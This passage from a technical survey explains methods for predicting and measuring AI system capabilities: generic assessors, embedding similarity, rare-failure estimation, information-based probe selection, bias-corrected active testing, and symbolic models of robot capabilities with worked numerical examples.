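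The researchers used two collections. One had 37,529 reasoning questions and 14 OpenAI models, with four versions of GPT-4 as the new systems. The other had 4,285 questions and 30 models, with Claude and Llama models as the new systems. On new questions from familiar datasets, the generic assessor ranked successes above failures almost as well as assessors trained on thousands of the new system's own results. It usually matched or beat predictors that used only the earlier systems or only the 100 answers. Randomly chosen reference questions worked about as well as carefully selected ones, and larger reference sets helped little.

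All the assessors did worse on unfamiliar kinds of question, and none was consistently the best. Sometimes a predictor that ignored the new system's answers did better than the generic assessor. When the researchers kept arithmetic out of the training data, a version of the generic assessor with a random reference set had an AUROC below 0.4, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

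Later work has not removed this weakness. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) trained assessors for 41 language models on embeddings of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Even on new questions from the same test, most assessors did little better than guessing, and the best had an AUROC of about 0.7. Results were worse on a different benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. *PredictaBoard* also measured how many questions an assessor could select while keeping the system's error rate below a limit. That number dropped sharply once the limit was 10% or less, so these assessors could not identify a large set of tasks on which a system was safe to use.

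### Similar text and opposite results

*Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues, 2026) studies routing, the problem of choosing which language model should answer each question. Its results may explain the gap between familiar and unfamiliar questions. For questions from familiar benchmarks, more than 95% of the 100 questions with the most similar embeddings came from the same benchmark. A rule that knew only which benchmark or topic a question came from did about as well as more complex methods. Good predictions on familiar data may therefore reflect little more than an average for each type of question.

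They then removed each question's own benchmark from the training data. About 80% of the neighbours now came from a single other benchmark, which was rarely the one with the most useful results. They scored each choice of model by its accuracy minus a penalty for cost. On two large collections of questions, choosing by neighbours scored 0.662 and 0.753, while always using the best single model scored 0.662 and 0.758.

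The researchers improved the predictions by measuring similarity with the internal state of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, after it had read the question, instead of with a text embedding. With the same 100-neighbour rule, the scores rose to 0.701 and 0.773. An outside evaluator can use this measure because it requires access to the open model and not to the system under test. The new neighbours more often had the same answer format as the question, but this explained only part of the improvement. Whether success varies smoothly depends on the measure of similarity, so evaluators should test the measure on a kind of task left out of the training data.

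Even tasks with nearly the same text can have opposite results. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, gives examples of science questions where a typo or a doubled space changed a language model's answer from right to wrong. Swapping in easily confused words changed about fifty answers for each model, but average accuracy hardly changed because some answers became wrong while others became right.

Many of these reversals are compatible with smooth success rates. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models on altered French questions and found that right answers became wrong mostly where the model's two most probable answers had been nearly tied. In a near tie, the model may succeed about half the time on either wording, so a single answer is a noisy measurement of that rate. The evaluator can average the results over several wordings.

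The assumption fails when a small change in the text makes a real difference to the task. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) asked a language model to change one word of a programming problem so that the problem looked very similar but a correct solution would no longer pass the original tests. A system that had memorised the original solution could solve the first version and fail the second, even if their embeddings were almost identical.

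Suppose the robot clears plates in all 20 trials and glasses in none, and the embedding places the two descriptions a tenth of a length scale apart. With the prior and sampling error from the dish example, the Gaussian process predicts 52% success for plates and 48% for glasses, with a standard deviation of 7 points. Both predictions are badly wrong, but the evaluator can see the conflict in the raw results and add a coordinate for the material. If the evaluator had tested only plates, the model would predict 95% for glasses, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the evaluator could not detect the error from the results.

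### Failures too rare to sample

Some failures occupy such a small part of the task space that an evaluator is unlikely to sample them. Suppose a system always fails on one task in 10,000. A hundred random probes have a 1% chance of including such a task, and it takes about 30,000 probes to reach a 95% chance. Until a probe finds the failure, the surrogate will predict success on those tasks, because the system succeeded on all the neighbouring ones. A search like ProEval's can find these failures sooner, but only if they resemble failures that the evaluator has already seen or that occurred in earlier systems.

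These failures still matter for a system that handles billions of requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each test query would produce a harmful response. The highest probability in a sample grows predictably with the number of queries, and they used this to forecast risks for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. Such a forecast can show that a failure is likely at a given scale, but not which task it will happen on.

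Estimating the probability of a known type of rare failure also takes a lot of computation. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) made this more efficient in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* by concentrating sampling on partly written answers that seemed to be heading towards the failure. They identified those answers using the model's internal representations, which an outside evaluator cannot see.

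Searching for failures from the outside avoids this obstacle, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding a failure is not the same as estimating its probability. An evaluator who has found a failure can test variations of the task to see how far the failure extends, and check logs of ordinary use to see how often such tasks occur.

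## Choosing the most informative probe

Before each trial, an evaluator can use the capability model to work out how each possible result would change it, and then run the probe with the largest expected effect. This helps to avoid trials with easily predicted results, which are common when the evaluator picks tasks at random.

### Information gain

Information gain is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the capability model from one more probe. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 1 bit, a 90–10 split has 0.47 bits, and certainty has none. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *ALINE*, define the gain from a probe x as

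gain(x) = H(current beliefs) − average of H(beliefs after the result of x).

In the example from the first section, system A always succeeds on four of five task types and never on the fifth, while system B succeeds 80% of the time on every type. An evaluator who considers them equally likely starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. A trial of the fifth type has a 40% chance of success, which would prove that the system is B, and a 60% chance of failure, which would raise the probability of A to 83% and leave 0.65 bits of uncertainty. The expected remaining uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.39 bits, so the expected gain is 0.61 bits. A trial of any other type has an expected gain of only 0.11 bits.

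*Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (*Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (2025)) gives an equivalent formula:

gain = entropy of the result − average entropy of the result once the true model is known.

For the fifth type this is 0.97 − 0.36 = 0.61, as before. The second term cannot be negative, so the gain never exceeds the entropy of the result. If the evaluator is 99% sure of a result, the probe's expected gain is at most 0.08 bits.

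### Randomness that probing cannot remove

A task with an uncertain result can still provide little information about which model is true. Suppose every model under consideration gives a task a 50% chance of success. The result has the maximum entropy of 1 bit, but it would still have 1 bit if the evaluator knew the true model, so the information gain is zero. The entropy that remains when the true model is known is irreducible, because it comes from randomness in the system or its environment. Learning which model is true can remove only the rest.

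In practice the evaluator rarely knows a success rate exactly. Suppose one task has had 500 successes in 1,000 trials and another is untried, with a uniform prior for both. The next trial has an expected information gain of 0.28 bits for the untried task and about 0.0007 bits for the other. A rule that chose the task with the most uncertain result would rank them equally, because the predicted chance of success is 50% for both.

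*Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) measured the effect of confusing reducible and irreducible uncertainty, using images for which both could be calculated exactly. The images were chosen to train a classifier, not to test one. With the same number of labels, choosing by reducible uncertainty improved accuracy 1.6 times as much as choosing by entropy.

The gain is an average, and a single surprising result can leave the evaluator less certain. For example, an evaluator who is 95% sure of System B becomes only 79% sure after seeing a failure on the fifth type. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) notes such cases but proves that reducible uncertainty falls on average as observations accumulate.

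### Fisher information and the adaptive loop

For an ability scale, a simpler quantity can replace information gain. Fisher information measures how sharply a result distinguishes between neighbouring values of the ability θ. In the Rasch model, the chance of success is p = σ(θ − b), and the log-probability of a result y (1 for success, 0 for failure) is

y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p).

As θ increases, p rises at the rate p(1 − p), so the slope of this expression simplifies to y − p. Fisher information is the average of the squared slope, which is the variance of y:

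I = p(1 − p).

An item that the system has a 50% chance of passing (p = 0.5) gives 0.25 units of information about the system's ability, and one that it has a 90% chance of passing (p = 0.9) gives 0.09. Information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is about 1/√(total information). A standard error of 0.3 therefore requires 1/0.3² ≈ 11.1 units, or 45 items at p = 0.5 and 124 items at p = 0.9.

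This formula is consistent with the last section. It favours the item with the most uncertain result only because the Rasch model assumes that success rises equally sharply with ability on every item. In the two-parameter model, the information is a²p(1 − p), where a is the item's discrimination. A task with a 50% success rate at every level of ability has a discrimination of zero and gives no information.

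The evaluator can now choose items one at a time:

1. Take the item difficulties from the source systems, and start with a prior for the new system's ability.
2. Calculate p(1 − p) for every unused item at the current ability estimate.
3. Run the system on the item with the highest value.
4. Update the posterior with the result.
5. Return to step 2, until the standard error is small enough or the budget runs out.

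With a standard normal prior, the first item has a difficulty of about 0. If the system passes, the posterior mean rises to 0.41, so the next item has a difficulty of about 0.4. If the system fails that one, the mean falls to 0.06, so the third item is about as difficult as the first. Balkır and colleagues extend the loop to tasks marked on a continuous scale, such as the quality of a summary. The information becomes μ(1 − μ)/k, where μ is the expected mark and k is a noise level estimated from earlier systems.

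### Several abilities at once

When a system has several abilities, the evaluator tracks accumulated information in a matrix Λ, which starts from the prior. An item with discrimination vector a adds p(1 − p)·aaᵀ to Λ. *On the Asymptotics of Item Selection in Multidimensional Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2026) describes D-optimal selection, which picks the item that maximises the determinant of the new matrix. This shrinks the volume of the region that probably contains the true abilities. A-optimal selection instead minimises the sum of the variances of the ability estimates.

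She and Lin use an equivalent form of the D-optimal rule, which picks the item with the highest value of

p(1 − p) · aᵀΛ⁻¹a.

If the ability estimates are uncorrelated, the second factor is the sum, over all abilities, of the item's squared discrimination times the ability's current variance. Suppose a robot's planning ability has a variance of 0.25 and its gripping ability has a variance of 1, and all discriminations are 1. An item that needs only planning, with a 50% chance of success, scores 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 0.06. An item that needs only gripping, with an 80% chance of success, scores 0.16 × 1 = 0.16. The evaluator should therefore choose the gripping item, even though its result is easier to predict.

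The multidimensional procedure that beat the Rasch model for She and Lin's data-analysis agent uses this rule. With 100 questions, Rasch-based selection was hardly more accurate than random sampling, so nearly all the improvement came from modelling several abilities. The rule cannot separate abilities that every item requires together. *When Can Text Embeddings Replace Item Calibration?* (2026) warns that the standard errors and stopping decisions are invalid in that case.

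### Different questions need different probes

The best probe depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Suppose a robot has attempted four kinds of kitchen task, and the evaluator can run only one more trial.

| Task | Predicted success | Standard deviation | Share of use | Best probe for estimating or finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plates | 90% | 10 points | 80% | average success in ordinary use |
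| Bowls | 80% | 15 points | 10% | the edge of reliable performance |
| Glasses | 55% | 10 points | 5% | ability on the Rasch scale |
| Pans | 20% | 10 points | 5% | failures |

To estimate ability, the evaluator chooses glasses, where p(1 − p) is highest. The other aims treat each task's success rate as a separate unknown. To estimate the average, the evaluator chooses plates, because errors about the most common task affect the average most. One more trial with plates is expected to reduce the standard deviation of the average from 8.2 to 7.7 points, while a trial of any other task would barely reduce it.

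If the owner will leave the robot unsupervised only on tasks with at least an 80% success rate, bowls are the natural choice to test, because the evaluator is least sure whether the robot's success rate on them reaches 80%. To find failures, the evaluator chooses pans, the only task on which the robot probably fails more often than it succeeds. If some failures are much more harmful than others, the evaluator can also weight each predicted failure rate by the harm a failure would cause.

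These aims do not conflict if one ability determines success on every task, because a good estimate of that ability would also give average performance and the edge of the system's capabilities. The same item would then serve all three aims. With several abilities, the evaluator has to decide which predictions matter. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) wanted to predict scores on many benchmarks, so they chose the items that most reduced the variance of those predictions. This V-optimal rule worked better than the alternatives in preliminary experiments. It selects few items that mainly measure abilities with little effect on the target benchmarks.

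ProEval, the Gaussian-process method described earlier, also separates these aims. Huang and colleagues search for failures only among questions that the system will probably fail, but to estimate an average, they choose the question that most reduces the estimate's variance.

To rank several systems, the evaluator must also choose which system to run. Balkır and colleagues stop testing systems whose order is already clear and give the remaining trials to close competitors. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) compares methods that choose tasks and pairs of agents as they go. Elo, the rating system from chess, was consistently reliable even with randomly chosen tasks and agents, although a newer rating method did better on Atari games. Choosing tasks to represent the whole set proportionally helped most when the tasks ranked the agents very differently.

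### Why the raw average is biased

Probes chosen for their information do not represent ordinary use, so a system's average score on them can be a badly wrong estimate of its usual performance. In an extreme case, adaptive testing on the Rasch scale matches the items to the system's ability, so weak and strong systems both pass about half of them. One solution is to fill in the missing results with a model's predictions, as with the rebuilt benchmark score in the section on ability. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2022) develops this approach for general use, but any error in the predictions passes directly into the estimate.

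The other solution is to weight the results. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) introduced a framework in which the evaluator draws each probe at random with unequal, known probabilities, then gives each result an importance weight, which is larger for tasks that were less likely to be chosen.

Suppose a pool contains 20 tasks that look difficult and 80 that look easy. The system fails 50% of the difficult tasks and 5% of the easy ones, so its true failure rate is 14%. If the evaluator gives half the probes to each group, the expected raw average is 27.5%. As in the first section, the evaluator can correct this by weighting each result by its group's share of the pool divided by that group's share of the probes, which is 0.4 for a difficult task and 1.6 for an easy one. The expected weighted average is 14%, the true rate.

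These weights are exact if the evaluator may draw the same task twice. Otherwise each draw changes the chances of the tasks that remain. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, proved that the following weight for the m-th of M probes, from a pool of N tasks, removes the bias:

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1),

where q is the probability with which the evaluator chose that task from those remaining. For the first of ten probes in the example, the weight is 0.45 for a difficult task and 1.55 for an easy one. With uniform sampling, every weight is 1.

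The proof requires every remaining task to have some chance of selection. An evaluator who never probed the easy tasks would miss their failures, and the weighted estimate would be 10% on average instead of 14%. The adaptive loop has this problem because it always takes the highest-scoring item. Farquhar and colleagues suggest choosing a task at random a small fraction of the time, which gives every task a known chance of selection.

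### What the weights cost

Weighting removes the bias, but the resulting estimate can be more or less precise than one from random sampling. The table shows the variance contributed by one probe in the example when the same task can be drawn more than once. The last column shows the variance if the evaluator has misjudged the easy-looking tasks and the system fails 30% of them instead of 5%.

| Share of probes on difficult-looking tasks | Variance if the guess is right | Variance if the guess is wrong |
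|---|---|---|
| 20% (random sampling) | 0.120 | 0.224 |
| 44% | 0.083 | 0.274 |
| 50% | 0.084 | 0.308 |
| 71% | 0.120 | 0.584 |

The equal split reduces the variance by 30% if the guess is good, so the evaluator needs 30% fewer probes for the same precision. If the guess is bad, the split increases the variance by 37%, because each unexpected failure on an easy-looking task counts 1.6 times and makes the estimate vary more between samples.

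Kossen and colleagues (2021) recommend sampling each task in proportion to its expected loss, meaning the expected size of the system's error. If the evaluator knew every loss in advance, one probe chosen this way would give the exact average. With uncertain pass-or-fail results, the rule would put 71% of the probes on difficult tasks, which is no better than random sampling even when the guess is right. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) uses the root-mean-square loss instead. For pass-or-fail results, this is the square root of the failure probability, which puts 44% of the probes on difficult tasks and gives the lowest variance.

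Irreducible randomness contributes nothing to information gain, but it matters here because a weighted average uses only the observed results, and noise in those results makes the average less precise. Kossen and colleagues therefore include both reducible and irreducible uncertainty when deciding where to sample.

Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the method's computation enough to make it practical for language models. Their surrogate is a language model given a few labelled examples in its prompt, with no further training. It can be much smaller than the system under test. On four text-classification datasets, the typical estimation error was 32% lower than with random sampling. The method did poorly with one combination of models and data, which they traced to many wrong labels in the dataset. Wrong labels can be especially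 harmful here because the system's correct answer to a mislabelled easy question counts as a failure and carries a large weight.

The method has been harder to apply to systems that write free text. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that weighted sampling did no better than random sampling on four benchmarks. Measuring the surrogate's uncertainty over the meaning of its answers rather than their wording didn't fix this. They attribute the result to the weights, because the surrogate was often confident on questions that were hard for the tested system.

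Their alternative is to divide the questions into five groups by the surrogate's uncertainty, sample at random within each group, and weight each group's average by the group's size. They give more probes to groups where the surrogate's repeated answers disagree, but add a constant so no group gets too few. With their settings, a question in the most heavily sampled group is at most 1.67 times as likely to be chosen as one in the least sampled group. This limit probably explains part of the method's robustness, because it reduces the harm a bad guess about the groups can do.

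*Generative Active Testing* (Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the importance weights but changes the measure of uncertainty. It turns each multiple-choice question into a statement built from the model's second-ranked answer and asks the model to judge whether that statement is true. This makes uncertainty comparable across questions with different options. On two medical datasets and one school science dataset, the paper's best rule reduced estimation error by about 40% overall. Sampling by raw entropy increased the error by 88%, mainly because of the PubMedQA dataset.

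The paper's best rule scores each statement by −½(log p + log(1 − p)), where p is the model's probability that the statement is true. The printed formula gives confident answers higher scores, although the paper says the rule gives less weight to deceptively confident ones. The formula's scores also never fall below a fixed minimum, whereas entropy is close to zero for a confident answer. Sampling by entropy therefore rarely picks a confident mistake, and gives it a huge weight when it does. The rule may work well more because of its minimum score than for the reason the paper gives.

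Ashouritaklimi and colleagues reduce the variance further by using easily obtained predictions from a second model. This model predicts the correct answer to every question in the pool, which gives a rough loss for each one. The evaluator subtracts from each observed loss a multiple λ of the difference between that question's rough loss and the pool's average rough loss. These differences average to zero over the pool, so for a fixed λ the estimate stays unbiased even if the predictions are poor. At the best λ, the variance is multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the estimate and the correction. A correlation of 0.8 would remove 64% of the variance, but a badly chosen λ can increase it. Their experiments cover only numerical prediction and image classification.

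### Early estimates, batches and unequal costs

The adaptive loop works poorly until its estimate of ability is reasonably accurate. If the estimate is two units too low, the evaluator chooses items that the system has an 88% chance of passing, and each gives 0.105 units of information, less than half the maximum. Balkır and colleagues start with a very wide prior and require at least ten items per system before stopping. Krumdick and colleagues start from the average and spread of earlier systems' abilities, which helps if the new system resembles the earlier ones.

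Choosing one probe at a time is also inconvenient when the evaluator could run many at once. With ProEval's rule for estimating an average, the evaluator can plan a whole batch in advance, because in a Gaussian process the expected reduction in variance doesn't depend on the results. On the Rasch scale, the best items do depend on the results, so a batch chosen for one estimated ability may be entirely at the wrong level. Including items of varied difficulty protects against this. She and Lin's adaptive method had the lowest error in their study, but they deployed a fixed set of questions covering the whole range of difficulty because it was simpler to operate.

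Probes may also require very different numbers of tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. Krumdick and colleagues found that, with GPT-4o, an average question about faulty data tables used 60 times as many tokens as one about world religions. They divide each item's information by the number of tokens it is expected to use. An item that gives 0.09 units of information is then a much better choice than one that gives 0.25 units but uses 60 times as many tokens. With this method, reaching an average error of 7 points took 22,000 tokens instead of 141,000. Choosing items only for their low token use did not work well.

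Even when all probes cost the same, the most informative next probe may not be the best one to start a series with. Huang and colleagues note in *ALINE* that choosing each probe for its immediate information gain ignores how it affects later choices. They instead train a neural network on simulated problems to plan for the total gain over a series of probes.

### When the model behind the choice is wrong

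An evaluator calculates information gain with the current model, so a flawed model can lead it to choose poor probes. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) stresses that the calculation depends on how well the model can simulate future results. In ProEval's experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash, active selection reduced the average error from 2.7 points to 1.5 compared with random selection when the similarity between questions came from earlier systems' results. When the similarity came from unadjusted text embeddings, active selection raised the error from 9.2 points to 10.6 and did worse than random selection on five of nine datasets.

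Adaptive selection can also keep the evaluator from collecting evidence that the model is wrong. Consider again the system that gets 30% of easy arithmetic questions (difficulty −1) and 90% of hard legal questions (difficulty 1) right. At a starting ability estimate of 0, both kinds of question are equally informative under the Rasch model. If the evaluator starts with arithmetic and the system fails, the estimate falls, so the next question is also arithmetic. The loop ends with the same badly wrong prediction for law as a test of arithmetic alone. If the evaluator starts with law and the system succeeds, the estimate rises, and the loop continues with law. The estimate then approaches 3.2, which gives a predicted arithmetic score of 98%.

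In both cases the standard error shrinks as the answers accumulate, although the final estimate depends largely on the first question.

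## Symbolic models of conditions and outcomes

A symbolic capability model uses logical statements to describe when a command works and what side effects it may have, and it gives each outcome a probability. For the couple with the household robot, such a model would include the possibility that an order to clean the floor leaves the battery flat. The models described so far omit this because they predict only a score or a chance of success.

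### Predicates and the abstraction function

A predicate is a property or relation that is true or false of particular objects, such as at(robot, charger), or clean(l1) for a spot l1 on the floor. In a café simulation by Verma and colleagues, the raw state gives the position and orientation of every object as continuous numbers. An abstraction function converts this state into a list of the predicates that are true in it, such as "the robot is at table 4" and "the arm is empty".

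The function needs an exact test for each predicate. For toy blocks, *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* treats block a as being on block b if a is higher and has the same horizontal position. This test also wrongly counts the top block of a three-block tower as being on the bottom one.

An abstraction function also discards detail, because many raw states produce the same list. For the GPT-4.1-mini agent in the small grid, Bramblett and colleagues recorded which quarter of the grid the agent and the key were in, but not their exact squares.

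Their rule for the vacuum robot, described in words in the first section, looks like this in predicates:

| Part of the rule for clean(l1) | Statement |
|---|---|
| Condition | has(vacuum) and (charged or at(charger)) |
| Outcome with probability 0.50 | clean(l1), not charged |
| Outcome with probability 0.25 | clean(l1), at(charger) |
| Outcome with probability 0.25 | not charged |

These outcomes are called conditional probabilistic effects. If the starting state meets the condition, exactly one of them occurs, and every predicate not included in that outcome keeps its value. Suppose the robot has the vacuum and a charged battery but is away from its charger, and l1 is dirty. The order then has a 75% chance of leaving l1 clean and a 75% chance of leaving the robot away from its charger with a flat battery.

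A model that recorded only whether each order succeeded would mispredict longer jobs. Suppose the couple order the robot to clean l1 and then l2, and the same rule applies to both. If each order succeeds 75% of the time, this model would predict a 0.75 × 0.75, or 56%, chance that both spots end up clean. But the second order can work only if the first left the robot at its charger, which happens with probability 0.25. The actual chance is therefore 0.25 × 0.75, or 19%.

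### Capabilities and primitive actions

A primitive action is a single choice open to a system, such as a keystroke or a motor command. A capability is a change the system can bring about by planning its own sequence of actions. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities* illustrates the difference with a game in which the hero, Link, must defeat a monster, Ganon. The primitive actions are keystrokes, while the capability is described by a rule: if Link is next to Ganon and Ganon is alive, Link can reach a state in which Ganon is dead and its cell is empty. A software update can change a system's capabilities without changing its primitive actions.

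The same paper tested whether such rules help people. The researchers analysed answers from 84 participants. About half read descriptions of the keystrokes, and the rest read descriptions of six learned capabilities. Each participant saw five pairs of game images and chose the sequence of keystrokes or capabilities that led from one image to the other. The participants who read about capabilities were faster on all five questions and gave more correct answers. This shows that the rules are easier to reason with than keystrokes, but the study didn't compare them with other summaries, such as a short paragraph written by the developer.

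### From delivery workers to vacuum robots

Zhang and Kambhampati (2014) present an early probabilistic version in *Learning of Agent Capability Models with Applications in Multi-agent Planning*. They define a capability as the existence of some plan that leads from a state where certain facts hold to a state where certain other facts hold. In their example, a manager hires a temporary delivery worker and finds out only how many parcels arrive. An expert draws a network of causes, in which having money helps the worker rent a trolley and having a trolley helps the worker deliver a parcel. Every probability in the network has a Beta distribution, which the manager updates by counting successes and failures.

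Suppose the worker delivers eight of ten parcels with a trolley and one of four without. With uniform priors, the estimated chance of delivery is 75% with a trolley and 33% without. The manager can have a robot put a trolley in every van without knowing how the worker moves the parcels. The weakness is that the model omits whatever the expert forgot. Zhang and Kambhampati give the example of a driver who has a licence but cannot drive a manual car.

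*Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities* removed the need for an expert's network by finding capabilities in recordings of a system's behaviour, but its rules are deterministic. Verma and colleagues then developed QACE (Query-based Autonomous Capability Estimation), which learns probabilistic rules but needs the names of the capabilities in advance. They write the rules in the Probabilistic Planning Domain Definition Language, a standard planning language.

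In the café example, the robot can pick up an item if its arm is empty, its battery has charge, and it is at the item's location. It then has a 70% chance of ending up with the item in its hand, a 20% chance of losing its charge, and a 10% chance of changing nothing. The item and the location are variables in the rule, so it covers every can and plate on every table.

QACE assumes that each condition is a conjunction, a list of statements that must all hold. For each predicate, the method only has to determine whether the condition requires it to be true, requires it to be false, or omits it. It makes the same three-way choice for the effects.

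This assumption greatly reduces the testing needed. Suppose ten statements might matter, outcomes do not depend on chance, and the evaluator has found one state in which a command works. The evaluator can then identify the statements in the condition with ten tests, each changing one statement from that state. An arbitrary condition could require tests of all 1,024 combinations.

The vacuum rule shows what happens when the assumption is false, because its condition contains an "or". If the evaluator starts with a charged robot at its charger, neither removing the charge nor moving the robot away stops it from cleaning. The evaluator would conclude that only the vacuum matters, and would wrongly predict that a flat robot away from its charger can clean. If the evaluator starts with a charged robot away from its charger, removing the charge does stop it from cleaning. The evaluator would then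 conclude that the robot always needs a charged battery, and would wrongly predict that a flat robot at its charger can't clean. No single conjunction is correct for both of these flat robots and for a charged robot away from its charger.

Bramblett and colleagues' method, PCML, allows "or" in its conditions and gives one command different outcomes under different conditions. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026) adds such effects to models of primitive actions, including actions that change objects the command doesn't name, as when moving a tray moves everything on it. Each effect has its own condition, which is again a conjunction.

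### Automata learning and its oracle

Computer scientists have long learned models of unknown machines by choosing inputs and watching outputs. The result is an automaton, a diagram of the machine's internal states and the inputs that move it from one state to another. The classic algorithm, Angluin's L*, learns from a teacher through two kinds of query. A membership query returns the machine's response to one sequence of inputs. An equivalence query checks whether a finished model is correct, and if it isn't, the teacher supplies an input sequence on which the model fails.

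An evaluator can answer a membership query by running the system, but an equivalence query requires an oracle that already knows the right model. Verma and colleagues point out that nobody has such an oracle for a black-box system. The evaluator can test the model against the system instead, but tests can miss errors. For example, if a coffee machine gives a free cup after every thousandth coin, an evaluator who tries sequences of up to a hundred coins will find no error in a model without free cups. Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues (2019) explain in _L*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes_ that complete testing is impossible unless the evaluator knows an upper limit on the number of states.

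They nevertheless adapted the algorithm to machines that involve chance by replacing the oracle with repeated tests. One example is a faulty machine that, after a coin and a button press, produces coffee 80% of the time and otherwise resets. They proved that the learned model converges to the true one as the number of samples grows. The algorithm also infers the machine's states, which QACE and PCML do not.

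Automata learning can therefore do without an oracle, but its guarantee then holds only in the limit. Its states also have no built-in meaning for a user, who would see "state 17" rather than "the battery is flat". Symbolic methods take a vocabulary as given, so every state has a readable description. The vocabulary also supplies the missing upper limit on the number of states, since ten true-or-false statements allow at most 1,024. The guarantees for the learned probabilities still hold only in the limit, and the approach depends on whether the vocabulary is adequate.

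### Building a pessimistic and an optimistic model

PCML does not need a list of capabilities. It starts by making the system act at random in a simulator and treats each observed change, such as a door opening, as something a user could ask for. It then adds the same change for other objects of the same type. After a run, it records the abstract state at the start, the request, and the abstract state at the end. For each capability, it turns these records into rules as follows:

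1. List the different changes observed from each starting state.
2. Put starting states with the same list into one group.
3. Estimate the probability of each change by its share of the group's runs.
4. Write a condition that describes the group.

Suppose a user asks a robot with a charged battery to clean a dirty spot. The only facts that vary are whether the robot has the vacuum and whether the light is on, so there are four starting states.

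| Starting state | Runs | Spot clean | Battery flat, spot dirty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum, light on | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Vacuum, light off | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| No vacuum, light on | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| No vacuum, light off | 0 | – | – |

The two states with the vacuum have the same two possible outcomes, so they form one group. Of that group's 20 runs, 14 left the spot clean, so the rule gives a 70% chance of a clean spot and a 30% chance of a flat battery. The method doesn't calculate uncertainty intervals for these frequencies. The state without the vacuum and with the light on forms its own group, in which the battery always goes flat.

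The fourth state has no runs, and PCML handles it in two ways. The pessimistic model applies each rule only to states that the evaluator has seen. It predicts the mixed outcomes when the robot has the vacuum, and a certain flat battery when the robot has no vacuum and the light is on. It has no rule for the fourth state, in which the robot has no vacuum and the light is off.

The optimistic model extends each rule to every state that the data have not ruled out. The only state known to behave differently from the vacuum group is "no vacuum, light on", so the optimistic condition for the mixed outcomes is "has the vacuum, or the light is off". The condition under which the battery is certain to go flat becomes "no vacuum". Both rules now cover the fourth state, "no vacuum, light off", so a clean spot remains possible there.

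The two models make different predictions only for the fourth state, so that is the state to test. If ten runs from it all end with a flat battery, it belongs with the states where the robot doesn't have the vacuum. Both models then have the same two rules, one for a robot with the vacuum and one for a robot without it, and the light is no longer a condition.

### Soundness, completeness and convergence

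A model is sound if every outcome it allows can occur, and complete if it allows every outcome that can occur. Neither definition depends on how probable the outcomes are, so a model can be sound and complete even if it assigns a 1% probability to an outcome whose true probability is 99%.

Verma and colleagues prove that QACE's rules are sound with respect to the system itself if every predicate in the vocabulary also belongs to the true model. The rules are also complete if the vocabulary contains all the true model's predicates. The estimated probabilities converge to the true ones as the number of runs grows, provided that the outcomes are identifiable, meaning that there is at least one starting state from which every outcome looks different.

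For example, under the vacuum rule, if l1 is already clean, an evaluator cannot distinguish "clean, battery flat" from "battery flat", because both end with a clean spot and a flat battery. The evaluator would see that result 75% of the time but could not tell that the two outcomes have probabilities of 50% and 25%. If the spot starts dirty, the evaluator can tell them apart, and Verma and colleagues' proof counts only runs from such starting states.

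Bramblett and colleagues' first theorem compares the models only with the recorded runs. Because all the states in a group showed the same set of outcomes, the pessimistic model allows exactly what was recorded, so it is sound and complete with respect to those runs.

The main text of the paper calls the optimistic model sound, but the appendix correctly proves that it is complete. The model is not sound with respect to the record because, in the example, it allows a robot without a vacuum to clean a spot in the dark, which nobody has observed.

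The next two theorems show that some finite set of observations will make the optimistic and pessimistic models agree, since a finite vocabulary can describe only finitely many states, and that if the evaluator has also seen every possible outcome of every request in each state tried, models that agree allow exactly the outcomes that the system can produce. The proof is by contradiction. If a state with a possible outcome were untried, the optimistic model would allow something that the pessimistic model doesn't, so the two could not agree.

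A fourth theorem is that the variational distance (the average gap between the model's outcome probabilities and the system's) goes to zero as the number of runs grows without limit. The proof uses a separate frequency for each starting state, although a rule has only one set of probabilities for its whole group of states.

In the example, if the true success rates are 90% with the light on and 50% with it off, equal numbers of runs in the two states will always give a pooled rate of about 70%, which is 20 points off for each state. Rules of this kind can match the true probabilities only if states with the same possible outcomes also have the same probabilities of those outcomes, or if the method splits the groups further.

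According to the last theorem, once the two models agree, any model that is complete for the record must agree with them and with the system. This is false unless the evaluator has seen every possible outcome, a premise that the proof uses but the statement omits. Suppose all ten runs with the vacuum and the light on had succeeded, which happens 35% of the time if the true success rate is 90%. Once the evaluator had tried the fourth state, the pessimistic and optimistic models would wrongly agree that the robot never fails with the vacuum and the light on, and the evaluator could not detect the error by comparing them.

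### When the premises fail

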